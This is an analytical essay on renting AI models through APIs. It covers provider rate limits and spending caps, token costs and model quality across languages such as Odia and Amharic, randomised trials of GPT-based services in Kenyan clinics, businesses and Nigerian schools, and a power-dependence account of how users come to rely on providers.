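OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes a free tier, limited to $100 a month, and three paid tiers called Build, Launch and Grow. A customer enters Build after buying $5 of credit and moves up automatically as its total purchases grow.

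Build's limit of a million tokens a minute for GPT-6 Astra is high by past standards. Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, recorded the limits on OpenAI's then flagship in September 2025. A customer who had spent $5 could send 500,000 tokens a minute, up from 30,000 that summer, and one who had spent $1,000 could send 40 million, the highest limit. The entry limit on the flagship has therefore risen more than thirtyfold since the summer of 2025. For the insurer or a company in New York, $1,000 is a small sum, but it is about half a year's income for an average Kenyan.

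Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a monthly spending cap for each of the company's tiers, Start, Build and Scale. A customer who reaches the cap loses service until the first day of the next month, unless they ask for a higher limit. The table shows how many people a small advice service could serve within each cap if each person asked one short question a day. Claude Haiku 4.5 is Anthropic's cheapest current model, at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

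| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Users, with Fable 5.2 | Users, with Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | About 700 | About 5,600 |
| Build | $1,000 | About 1,400 | About 11,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | About 280,000 | About 2.2 million |
| Custom | None | By negotiation | By negotiation |

On the entry tier, a service could support a village if it used the best model, or a small town if it used the cheapest. These are upper estimates because they leave out long instructions, follow-up questions and written-out working.

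The monthly spending cap will usually stop a small service long before the rate limit does. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a tier on which Fable 5.2 can write 100,000 tokens a minute, or 200 short answers. At that rate, a service on the Start tier would reach its $500 cap in under two hours. Even if the Start tier allowed only a tenth of that rate, the $500 would last less than a day. The rate limit would matter mainly in a sudden rush, such as when a storm warning sends every farmer to the service at once.

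Google also ties its tiers to a customer's payment history. The first paid tier had a cap of $250 in June 2026, according to a copy of Google's billing guide kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026). When a provider raises its prices, a cap in dollars allows less use. In December 2026, $250 buys about 111,000 short answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, and it will buy half as many after the price doubles in January.

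### Who gets served when capacity is short

As OpenAI points out, rate limits protect small customers by stopping heavy users from crowding them out. Spending caps also protect them from the large bills that an agent stuck in a loop or a thief with a stolen key can run up overnight.

But the same system lets large customers buy priority. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* lets enterprise customers pay in advance for capacity on top of their rate limits, guaranteed even at peak demand. Google offers its enterprise customers something similar. Anyone can pay OpenAI double for its "fast mode". None of this hurts small customers when there is plenty of computing power, but when there is a shortage, the provider has already promised part of its capacity, and customers without a reservation share what is left.

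Anthropic's limits for 2026 suggest that capacity is scarcer for its largest models than for the rest. On the same tier, a customer can send four times as many tokens a minute to Opus 5.5 as to the larger Fable 5.2. Anthropic rations Fable more tightly for subscribers to its chat service. Pro subscribers must buy extra credits to use it at all, and those on the more expensive Max and Ultra plans can use only half their weekly allowance on it. Anthropic may have set these rules as much to control its costs as to cope with a shortage of machines.

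On balance, the limits do small users little harm in normal times and favour large ones in a shortage. Entering OpenAI's paid tiers takes only a $5 purchase, and the insurer would probably never notice its rate limit. Small organisations that serve many people are the most likely to hit the limits. Anthropic applies its limits to each organisation, so a health ministry that answers questions for an entire country counts as one customer. Even on the Scale tier and with the cheapest model, it could serve about 2.2 million people a day. Kenya has more than 50 million people, so a national service there would have to negotiate a custom arrangement with Anthropic's sales staff.

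## How well the models serve different languages

Providers set prices and rate limits in tokens, and the same message takes more tokens in some languages than in others. An Odia speaker in eastern India may need five times as many tokens as an English speaker to ask the same model the same question. The answer may also be worse, because the model was trained on far less Odia than English. These problems have different causes, and one can be severe in a language where the other is mild.

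### How a tokenizer splits text

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. A developer builds it before training the model, usually with a method called byte-pair encoding. The method starts with a large sample of writing, broken into bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It repeatedly joins the most common pair of neighbouring units into a new token, until the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, reaches a chosen size. The vocabulary has about 100,000 entries for GPT-4 and 200,000 for GPT-5, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*.

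A tokenizer's training sample is usually mostly English, so common English words get tokens of their own. The tokenizer leaves rare sequences as bytes, so one letter of a rare script can take two or three tokens. English's advantage comes only from its share of the sample. Serval (2026) found in *The Invisible Language Tax* that DeepSeek's tokenizer needs 5 percent fewer tokens for news in Chinese than for the same news in English, while OpenAI's needs 26 percent more.

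### One paragraph in three languages

Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted the tokens in 2,009 English sentences and their professional translations into the languages of India. With the tokenizer that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share, the average English sentence took 26.09 tokens. Hindi took 1.57 times as many tokens, and Odia took 5.01 times as many.

The table applies those averages to a ten-sentence paragraph. The bill is what a customer would pay to send GPT-5 the paragraph 10,000 times and get back a reply of the same length in the same language each time. It is based on November 2026 prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

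| Language | Tokens in the paragraph | Bill for 10,000 exchanges | Paragraphs that fit in 128,000 tokens | Paragraphs a minute under a cap of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 261 | $29 | 490 | 3,830 |
| Hindi | 410 | $46 | 312 | 2,440 |
| Odia | 1,307 | $147 | 98 | 765 |

The fourth column matters because a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. A contract that fits easily in English may not fit in Odia. An Odia reply also takes about five times as long to arrive, since the model writes one token at a time. To match the English price, an Odia service would have to use GPT-5 mini, a weaker model that costs a fifth as much per token.

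Only text in the local language costs more. The Nairobi insurer can write its instructions and request summaries in English, so it pays extra only for the letters, and the extra is modest if they are in Swahili. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) found that Swahili needs 1.42 times as many tokens as English for 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on the same OpenAI tokenizer. The ratio also depends on the kind of text. Bengali takes 1.72 times as many tokens as English in Arimbur and colleagues' sentences, but 1.56 times as many in the programming lessons used in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026).

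In long agent jobs, the cost gap between languages can be larger than the gap in token counts. Google charged $2 per million tokens for prompts to Gemini 3.1 Pro of up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated an agent that added the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens at every step and reread the whole context each time without caching. The French version crossed the 200,000-token threshold at step 29 and the English version at step 41. Between those steps, each French step cost 2.8 times as much as the English one, although French used 1.41 times as many tokens.

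*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) estimates that a GPT-5 assistant answering a million queries a month, with 1,000 words each way, would cost $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. These dollar figures are too high because they assume an input price double the one OpenAI listed in November. The ratios between languages can also mislead, because Somide compares tokens per word, and words carry different amounts of meaning in different languages. One Zulu word can express what takes several words in English, so counting tokens per word overstates Zulu's cost. Somide puts it at 2.26 times that of English, while Câmara, who compares whole texts, puts it at 1.62 times. For Yoruba, Somide's method understates the cost, giving 1.85 times English where Câmara's gives 3.14. Amharic costs about seven times as much as English by either method.

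### How much newer tokenizers have helped

In 2023, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that GPT-4's tokenizer needed about three times as many tokens for Arabic as for English, and up to 15 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar. Somide credits Ahia and colleagues with showing that same year how such differences lead to unequal bills across 22 languages. These findings made the problem well known, but they describe tokenizers that the leading developers have since replaced.

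The table shows Arimbur and colleagues' measurements of how many tokens the same text takes in each language for every token it takes in English. Mistral Nemo is a French open-weight model, and Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Mistral Nemo | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.79 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.21 |
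| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 12.93 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 12.45 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's newer tokenizer, used in GPT-4o, removed most of the token penalty relative to English for Hindi and Bengali, less of it for Odia and none of it for Santali. With GPT-4, people could cut their token use by half or more by typing Indian languages in Latin letters, but with GPT-4o this makes little difference for most of those languages. In Câmara's test, Amharic still needed 6.8 times as many tokens as English, down from 10 times.

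By Somide's count, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 needs about a third as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same Amharic text. A developer can also lower token counts for small languages without raising them for English. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a vocabulary the same size as GPT-4o's that needs fewer tokens for English and for 161 of 204 languages tested. Nobody has trained a model with it, so its effect on answer quality is unknown.

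A newer tokenizer can also split the same text into more tokens. Anthropic does not publish its tokenizer, but Serval measured the one behind Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's token-counting service. That tokenizer split a collection of English news into 84,000 tokens, while the others needed 52,000 to 54,000. In French it needed 122,000, against 71,000 for Mistral's. French speakers pay about the same premium over English on Claude as elsewhere, but everyone uses more tokens on Claude. The same document can therefore cost very different amounts on two models with the same price per token, so customers comparing providers should price a whole document.

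### Quality in well-served and poorly served languages

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), from the translation company RWS, is the broadest recent comparison. It had 53 models translate English sentences into each of 29 languages and then, in a fresh request, back into English. Three small models scored how much of the meaning survived, and their average scores broadly matched those of three professional linguists on a sample of 300 results. Because every test starts from English, English has no score of its own, and the closest substitutes are the scores for widely used languages such as German and Spanish.

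The table gives averages of the published scores on the 50 hardest sentences. A score of 1 means that all the meaning survived. The languages with the least support include Kinyarwanda, Tigrinya, Assamese and Quechua.

| Model | Weights | Nine best-supported languages | Ten in the middle | Ten least-supported languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
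| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 0.84 | 0.76 | About 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 0.86 | 0.74 | About 0.49 |

Every model does worse in the smaller languages, but the open-weight models' scores drop much more. Gemma 4 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 in German, so a German speaker loses little by using it. A Kinyarwanda speaker who could not use the closed models would probably lose a lot. The test can miss some errors, because a model can make a mistake when translating into a language and undo it when translating back, but this is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

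The gap has been narrowing. Across successive releases, the average score in the least-supported languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while in the best-supported languages it rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. These scores date from July 2026, and the newest models may do better.

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) looked beyond translation to topic classification and reading comprehension, and found that African languages had the lowest average scores on every model. Closed models tended to beat open ones there too, but the report could not establish why.

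Performance also varies widely among African languages. Somide collected GPT-4o's results on school maths problems that translators had put into African languages. The model solved 75 percent in Swahili and 24 percent in Wolof. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the gap shows that an average for "African languages" would be of little use to a Senegalese developer working in Wolof.

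Wolof needs about as many tokens per word as Swahili, so its tokenizer penalty can't explain such a low score. Across 15 languages, Somide found no link between tokens per word and accuracy. *The Token Tax* (Lundin et al., 2026) tested ten models on 16 African languages and found that more tokens per word reliably went with lower accuracy. Somide's result is the weaker evidence because it comes from one model and only 15 languages, too few to reliably detect a moderate link. Even if the link is real, fixing the tokenizer alone might not improve the answers much, because a language with little text online would tend to get both a poor tokenizer and a poorly trained model.

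### Speech

People who cannot read or type easily need models that understand speech, but these models can work very badly for small languages. In *Nufo*, Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026) assembled 174 hours of recordings in Ewe, a West African language with millions of speakers, and trained existing speech models further on them. The best of these, a version of OpenAI's open-weight model Whisper, still made about 38 errors for every 100 words spoken, counting wrong, missing and added words.

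A language model that receives such a transcript can guess some of the missing words from context, but not a policy number or the dose of a medicine. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) therefore tested numbers and names separately, using unscripted and noisy African speech from ten sectors, including health and finance. It found that modern speech models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, struggled to generalize to these conditions. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026), a wider comparison by Microsoft researchers in Nairobi, tested 52 speech models in 39 African languages. It measured speed as well as accuracy, since a slow model may be useless on cheap hardware.

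### What outsiders can change

API-only access might widen these gaps, because the people with the most reason to improve a model's Odia or Ewe cannot change its tokenizer or weights. Câmara, who founded a Brazilian company that develops its own models, points out that a model learns a separate set of numbers for each token, so anyone who replaces the tokenizer must retrain that part of the model. He adds that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, changes its style more easily than it adds knowledge.

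Access to a model's weights helps developers improve its quality in a particular language. Keli and colleagues could adapt Whisper to Ewe because OpenAI had published its weights. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) reports that a small open model fine-tuned on African text beat Google Translate in Twi.

Adapting an open-weight model helps much less with the tokenizer. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary, French still needed 1.43 times as many tokens as English, down from 1.56. Sarvam kept Mistral's tokenizer for its Sarvam-M model, so Odia still took almost 13 times as many tokens as English. That ratio fell to 1.43 only when Sarvam used a new tokenizer for its 30B model.

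A tokenizer is easiest to fix before the model is trained. In a small experiment, Serval built tokenizers from different mixtures of French and English. Raising the French share from zero to a quarter cut the number of tokens used for French from about 1.8 times the number for English to 1.17 times. Whoever trains the model chooses this mixture, and publishing the weights later does not change it.

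The quality scores also weaken the argument, at least for now. The closed models' lead is largest in the languages with the least support, so speakers of those languages gain the most from API access. That lead may come from OpenAI and Anthropic having more data and computing power rather than from keeping the weights private, and local developers might improve GPT-5.5's Kinyarwanda further if they had its weights.

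API customers have several ways to get better results in their language, though none will make a model proficient in a language it can barely process. They can put a glossary and sample translations in the prompt, or have their software find relevant local documents and add them to each request. For a long agent job, they can translate the question into English, let the agent work in English, and translate only the final answer back. This saves tokens, but each translation can lose meaning, and Burkert and colleagues found that hints, irony and cultural references suffer most. Customers can also test several providers on their own text before choosing one.

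Outsiders can also improve closed models by publishing good text for developers to train on. Maltese and Kinyarwanda each make up about 0.003 percent of a large public collection of web pages, yet GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 in Maltese and 0.67 in Kinyarwanda. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese benefits from carefully translated texts and institutional support as an official language of the European Union. Rwanda could publish its laws and school books in matching Kinyarwanda and English versions without asking AI companies for permission. It would then have to wait for developers to train new models, and they might not use the texts.

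## Whether rented models have helped poorer users

Rented models benefit poorer users only if they improve an outcome, such as profits, exam marks or recovery from illness. A farmer may be able to reach a model, afford it and understand its answers, and still be no better off. User numbers and sales don't measure benefit, because people can use and pay for a service that doesn't help them.

FarmerChat, an advice app for farmers, runs on an OpenAI model. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports over a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil. In a 2025 survey of farmers who used the app, 70 percent said they had applied its advice within 30 days. This is stronger evidence of benefit than the number of users, but it doesn't show that harvests grew, and a survey of users can't show what they would have done without the app.

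Randomised trials give better evidence. Researchers decide by lottery who gets a service, then compare those people with the rest. Three trials in Kenya and Nigeria tested services built on OpenAI's closed models.

| Service | Model | With the service | Without it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business advice, Kenya, 2023 | GPT-4, over WhatsApp | 322 business owners | 318 business owners | Two to three months |
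| English tutoring, Nigeria, 2024 | GPT-4, through Microsoft's free Copilot | 657 pupils | 671 pupils | Six weeks |
| Clinical assistant, Kenya, 2025 | GPT-4o | 52 clinicians | 51 clinicians | Twelve weeks |

### Small businesses

The business owners in the Kenyan trial were about 26 on average, and just over half had finished college. Most sold food or clothes, farmed, or did computer work, and their average profit was about $140 a month. Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, surveyed them three times before the adviser became available and four times afterwards.

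The adviser had no detectable effect on average. In the later surveys, owners who had it earned 25,987 shillings a month and the others earned 25,699. But Otis and colleagues found that among owners whose businesses had started in the weaker half, those with the adviser did nearly 10 percent worse than those without it. In the stronger half, owners with the adviser may have done over 15 percent better. The evidence for the gain is weaker than the evidence for the loss, and the gain narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

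Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Otis and colleagues contrast a generic suggestion, cutting prices, with a specific one, a gaming business renting out new accessories. A mixed list of suggestions helps owners who can tell which ones suit their business, but it may leave other owners worse off than having no list.

GPT-4 was much weaker than the models now on sale. A newer one might make fewer bad suggestions, but it would still have only what the owner typed into WhatsApp to work with. The trial also can't compare using AI with using none, because 38 percent of the comparison group were already using ChatGPT at least once a week.

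### Schools

The Nigerian trial took place in nine public secondary schools in Benin City. For *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) held a lottery among pupils who had volunteered for after-school sessions. The winners, typically 15 years old, could attend twelve 90-minute sessions. They worked in pairs at a computer, starting from a prompt that told Copilot to tutor them rather than give them answers. A teacher kept them on task but did not teach the lesson.

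Pupils who won a place by lottery scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not. A gain of that size would move a pupil in the middle of the group ahead of about 59 percent of it. The winners also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their school's end-of-year exam. This result is more persuasive because the exam covered the whole year and the schools ran it independently. The paper's headline figure of 0.31 also counts answers to questions about AI and digital skills, which only the lottery winners had practised in the sessions.

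De Simone and colleagues equate the English gain from six weeks' work with 1.5 years of ordinary schooling. The conversion implies that a Nigerian pupil normally gains only about 0.16 standard deviations a year, so the 1.5-year figure reflects how little pupils learn in those schools as much as the chatbot's effect.

The comparison group got no extra sessions, so the trial can't separate the effect of Copilot from the effect of up to 18 extra hours of supervised English. De Simone and colleagues doubt that teacher time explains the result, because human tutoring usually has little effect in large groups. They suggest testing the programme against tutoring by teachers without computers, which would show whether Copilot adds anything beyond the extra teaching.

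Only 64 percent of the lottery winners and 50 percent of the other pupils took the final test. The effect stayed positive when the researchers made cautious assumptions about the missing pupils, but leaving out the largest school, which had a third of the pupils, cut the overall effect from 0.31 to 0.16. The researchers attribute this drop to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample should mainly make an estimate less precise, so that one school may account for much of the gain. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reproduced every table and figure from the team's data and code, which suggests the calculations are sound but doesn't address these problems.

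Other flaws probably made the effect look smaller than it was. Some pupils in the comparison group joined the sessions, and power cuts and internet failures interrupted the work.

Pupils with better marks and pupils from better-off homes gained the most. Those from poorer homes gained too, but many of them had hardly used a computer before. The programme therefore probably helped both richer and poorer pupils but widened the gap between them. Girls gained more than boys, although the inclusion of one low-scoring girls' school may explain that.

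The pilot cost about $48 a pupil, even though Copilot was free. Writing the lesson materials took nearly a third of the money, and the researchers estimate that each additional pupil would cost $9. A cheaper programme in Ghana lets pupils practise maths by text message with a tutor called Rori. According to the World Bank, two half-hour sessions a week over eight months produced nearly a full year of learning for about $5 a pupil.

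Access to a chatbot does not guarantee any of this. De Simone and colleagues cite an experiment in Türkiye in which AI help could harm later learning when pupils relied on it too heavily. The Nigerian programme worked hard to prevent this through its prompts and teachers, but a pupil using the same free chatbot alone at home would have neither those prompts nor a teacher.

### Clinics

Vyonne Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, thought a feverish four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow box on her screen prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri told the story in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The boy clearly benefited, but a trial is needed to establish how often patients benefit this way.

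Njeri works for Penda Health, a private chain of clinics. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officers' notes to the model as they type. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice they may open, or red for a warning they must read before continuing.

The first large study looked promising. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or about one treatment error avoided in every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared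 with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The research team came from Penda, OpenAI and the Nairobi county government.

A more independent team, led from a Kenyan medical research institute but still including Penda staff, then ran a randomised trial. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,347 patients for 14 days and counted treatment failures, which include deaths and symptoms that did not go away (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the rest.

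Michigan Public reported the same result as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, and both descriptions come from the paper. The two groups of clinicians were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and 90 saw one with it. The raw percentages mislead if some clinics have sicker patients than others. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 percent. The plausible range ran from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase, so the trial did not show that patients benefited.

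The study did rule out a large benefit. The tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients, or cause one extra. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves few failures to prevent. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Care seems to have improved. Expert reviewers were more likely to approve the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool, and patients in that group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. The model cost less than that, at 4 cents a patient, but that figure excludes the cost of building and supporting the software.

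The reviewers also examined 1,000 red warnings. They rated 92 percent of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the advice and ignored nearly a quarter. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72 percent of cases. As with the Kenyan business owners, how much the trained clinicians benefited depended largely on what they did with the advice.

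The effect did not vary detectably with the patient's age or sex. But all the patients attended urban clinics that already audited their clinicians' work. A rural public clinic without such audits might have more errors to catch, or it might lack the computers, internet connection and staff time that the tool needs.

### Farms

The evidence that farm advice apps raise yields is weaker than the reported gains suggest. Virtual Agronomist covered 200,000 plots in seven African countries within a year of its launch. The World Bank reports that users' yields were 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who did not use the app, but warns that farmers who sign up may be better managers or have better access to fertiliser. Those farmers might have had bigger harvests without the app.

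Trials under way should avoid that problem. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* is a registered plan for a trial of FarmerChat in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. The trial will measure yields and household income as well as knowledge. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes another Kenyan pilot, due to run until January 2027. FarmerChat's million users show that farmers want advice by phone, but results from such trials are needed to show whether it makes them richer.

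### Whether the services needed a rented frontier model

None of the three completed trials compared a rented model with one running on local machines, but how each service worked gives some idea of what would have happened with a local model.

Penda could probably change models most easily. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that any general model could replace GPT-4o. They adapted it to Kenya by putting local guidelines and sample responses in the prompt, which did not require access to the model's weights. They also valued speed over maximum capability, because advice is of little use once the patient has left for the pharmacy. A small open-weight model might therefore be good enough, though someone would have to test its medical advice first. Penda would still need the internet even if it ran the model inside the clinic, because its patient records are in the cloud.

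Penda made some of its earlier improvements without a language model. In 2019 and 2020 it added simple decision trees to its records system to remind clinicians of the guidelines for common conditions. Within a year, with other quality work also under way, adherence to the guidelines rose from 40 percent to over 90 percent. The decision trees covered only a narrow set of conditions, and AI Consult was Penda's attempt to cover the rest.

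In Nigeria, a local model could have kept the sessions going when the internet failed. The pupils were practising English, which small models handle well. Phi 4, the small model that outscored GPT-4 on science questions, has open weights. But the schools would have needed computers able to run it, while Copilot worked on the ones they already had.

FarmerChat relies on a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o Mini, a small, cheap closed model. Digital Green chose it instead of using only the largest models, so even a service with a million users did not need frontier models for most of its work. Frontier access probably matters more for farmers who speak languages like Kinyarwanda, where closed models have their largest lead.

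Renting let all these organisations start quickly, and there was hardly any good alternative for the business adviser in 2023. But the abilities these services used have since become common, and good results from GPT-4 are not evidence that a clinic or school needs the best model of 2026.

### Adopting and adapting

The World Bank reaches a similar conclusion in its *World Development Report 2026*. It advises most developing countries to adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local conditions, and only later, if ever, try to advance the frontier, and it expects adaptation to bring the biggest gains. When the World Bank (2026) released the report in August, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said these countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit.

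Some of what the World Bank calls "small AI" may depend entirely on a big company's API, so the case for small AI is not necessarily a case against renting. The term covers offline phone tools such as Nuru, which outperformed agricultural officers at diagnosing diseased leaves. It also covers services with a narrow purpose, and services that reach a large model in the cloud through a text or voice call on a basic phone.

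Few countries could afford to build a frontier model, so the case for adopting existing models first is strong. The report's overview bases its case for adaptation more on examples of imported tools that went wrong. A clinical tool in Nigeria recommended too many laboratory tests because it had learned from medical practice in richer countries. An eye-screening tool rejected over a fifth of nurses' photographs because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images. These cases show why tools should fit local conditions, but they don't measure how much an adapted tool improves on an unadapted one.

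Many of the report's success stories also involve predictive AI rather than language models. Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana changed their spending in response to AI weather forecasts, and Kenya's courts used an algorithm to assign cases to mediators. Such systems may be very useful to poor countries, but they are weak evidence about the value of access to GPT or Claude.

In a background review for the World Bank, Anja Sautmann and Jonas Weinert looked at 9,762 studies of AI in health care. They found 57 that tested tools for frontline care with real patients and staff in poorly resourced settings, and only 17 with evidence on whether the tool caused an improvement. In its overview, the World Bank acknowledges that definitive evidence of better public services at scale is hard to find.

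The overview states that the Kenyan business adviser benefited only owners who were already doing well, but does not mention that weaker owners' results got worse. A government reading it might assume that such a service would do no harm. If the government offered the adviser to every small business and the 2023 results held, the poorest owners could end up worse off even though the average result did not fall.

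### When the trial is over

The trials lasted between six weeks and about three months, too short to show how a provider treats a customer over several years. The model costs Penda 4 cents a patient, so Penda could absorb a substantial price rise. The 15-cent saving on antibiotics, if it is real and lasting, would cover the model's cost until the price almost quadrupled. The Nigerian schools paid nothing for Copilot, but Microsoft made no promise in the trial to keep it free.

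Even if the price stayed the same, the model could change. Agweyu and colleagues tested GPT-4o as it was in May 2025, and they note that their results apply to that version. If Penda moved to a newer model, the advice would probably improve, but clinicians would be using a model that the trial did not test.

The more users have learned from a service, the less they would lose if it stopped. A pupil in Benin City would keep the English she had learned. Penda's clinicians may also keep some of what they learned. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which their notes first triggered a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes. Agweyu and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that long reliance on the tool could erode clinicians' skills. To find out, researchers would have to switch the tool off for some clinicians and count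 their errors again.

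## What dependence is and how it differs from heavy use

A user depends on a provider to the extent that it would be worse off if the provider withdrew or worsened the service, even after switching to the best alternative. How much the user spends on the service is a poor guide to how dependent it is. Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, suggests asking people whether they would feel dependent on any one of ten drugstores within walking distance, and then whether they would if there were only one within fifty miles. Their answers would differ even if they bought the same medicines in both cases.

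### Where the definition comes from

The sociologist Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that power belongs to a relationship, not to a person. One party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. A party depends more on another the more it wants what the other can provide, and less the more easily it could get the same thing elsewhere. An employee who could easily take another job nearby therefore depends less on the current employer. Power in this sense is a potential, so it exists even if the stronger party never makes a demand.

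The economist Albert Hirschman had applied a similar idea to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's trade with Eastern Europe as a main example. In a passage that Baldwin quotes, Hirschman equates a country's gain from trade with its dependence on trade, because what it gains by trading is what it would lose if the trade stopped. A partner with less to lose could use that difference to win political concessions. Such an imbalance could develop without anyone planning it. Hirschman thought Germany first turned to south-eastern Europe before Hitler took power, simply because both had debts and weak currencies.

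What a country loses when its access ends equals what it gained from that access only if it can go back to living as it did before. An organisation that has closed the office that used to do the work cannot go back, so it may lose far more than it gained.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye called a country "sensitive" to an outside event if the event hurts it before it can change course, and "vulnerable" if it would still suffer after adjusting. An hour-long outage at a provider hurts every customer, which shows that they are all sensitive, but not which of them could be running on another model by the next day.

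Baldwin objects to calling sensitivity a kind of dependence, and compares this to confusing drinkers with alcoholics. He cites the economist Richard Cooper's point that trade can be most sensitive when a country can easily replace foreign goods with its own. Similarly, an AI customer whose software sends each request to whichever model is cheapest that day will react to a tiny price change but hardly depends on any one provider, so vulnerability is the better measure of dependence.

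### What the user would lose

Emerson left open exactly how wanting something and being able to get it elsewhere combine. The simplest way to put both in money is to add up what a sudden cut-off would cost over the following year:

**Loss from a cut-off = value of the present service − value of the outside option + switching cost + losses during the change**

The outside option is the best the user could do without the provider, such as using a rival's model, an open-weight model or its own staff. Both values are what the user has left after paying for the service. The last term covers the value lost while the outside option is being set up, which the subtraction leaves out. If setup takes four months, the user also loses four months of that option's value.

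Consider three invented users:

- A chain of clinics runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions. It sends and receives plain text, and the staff could connect it to another model in a day.
- A bank has built agents that check payments and prepare loan files around one provider's tools. Rebuilding and retesting them would take four months.
- A tax ministry uses a model to pick out suspicious tax returns. It has let go the examiners who used to do this and shut down their software. Other models could do the job, but the ministry would need nine months to hire people who could set one up and check its results.

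The table gives each user's figures in millions of dollars.

| | Clinics | Bank | Tax ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly bill | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Value of the present service | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Value of the outside option | 9.8 | 27 | 72 |
| Switching cost | 0.02 | 8 | 12 |
| Losses during the change | 0.03 | 9 | 54 |
| **User's loss from a cut-off** | **0.25** | **20** | **74** |
| Provider's loss | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

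The clinics spend ten times as much as the ministry but would lose only about one three-hundredth as much. Their loss would be 2.5 percent of the chatbot's annual value to them, compared with two thirds for the bank and over 90 percent for the ministry. Most of the ministry's loss would come from the nine months when nobody would be checking returns properly.

The clinics might still be in serious trouble if every language model disappeared at once. Baldwin notes that a country can depend on trade without depending on any particular partner. Similarly, the clinics depend much more on language models than on their current supplier. The value of their outside option therefore depends on what caused the cut-off. They could switch to a rival after a dispute with one company, but a government order could remove several suppliers at once.

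### What the provider would lose

A provider that would also suffer from a cut-off has a reason not to threaten one. Baldwin retells a story by the writer Norman Angell about two men in a leaky boat, one rowing and the other bailing. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he works harder. The bailer replies that the threat is empty because the rower would drown too.

Emerson measures each side's "power advantage" as the difference between its power and the other's. The last row of the table is based on the provider keeping half of each bill after paying to run the model. By Emerson's measure, the clinics have the advantage over their provider, which would lose six times as much as they would. Their heavy use gives them some bargaining power because they can move it to another provider. The bank would lose 40 times as much as its provider, and the ministry nearly 500 times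 as much.

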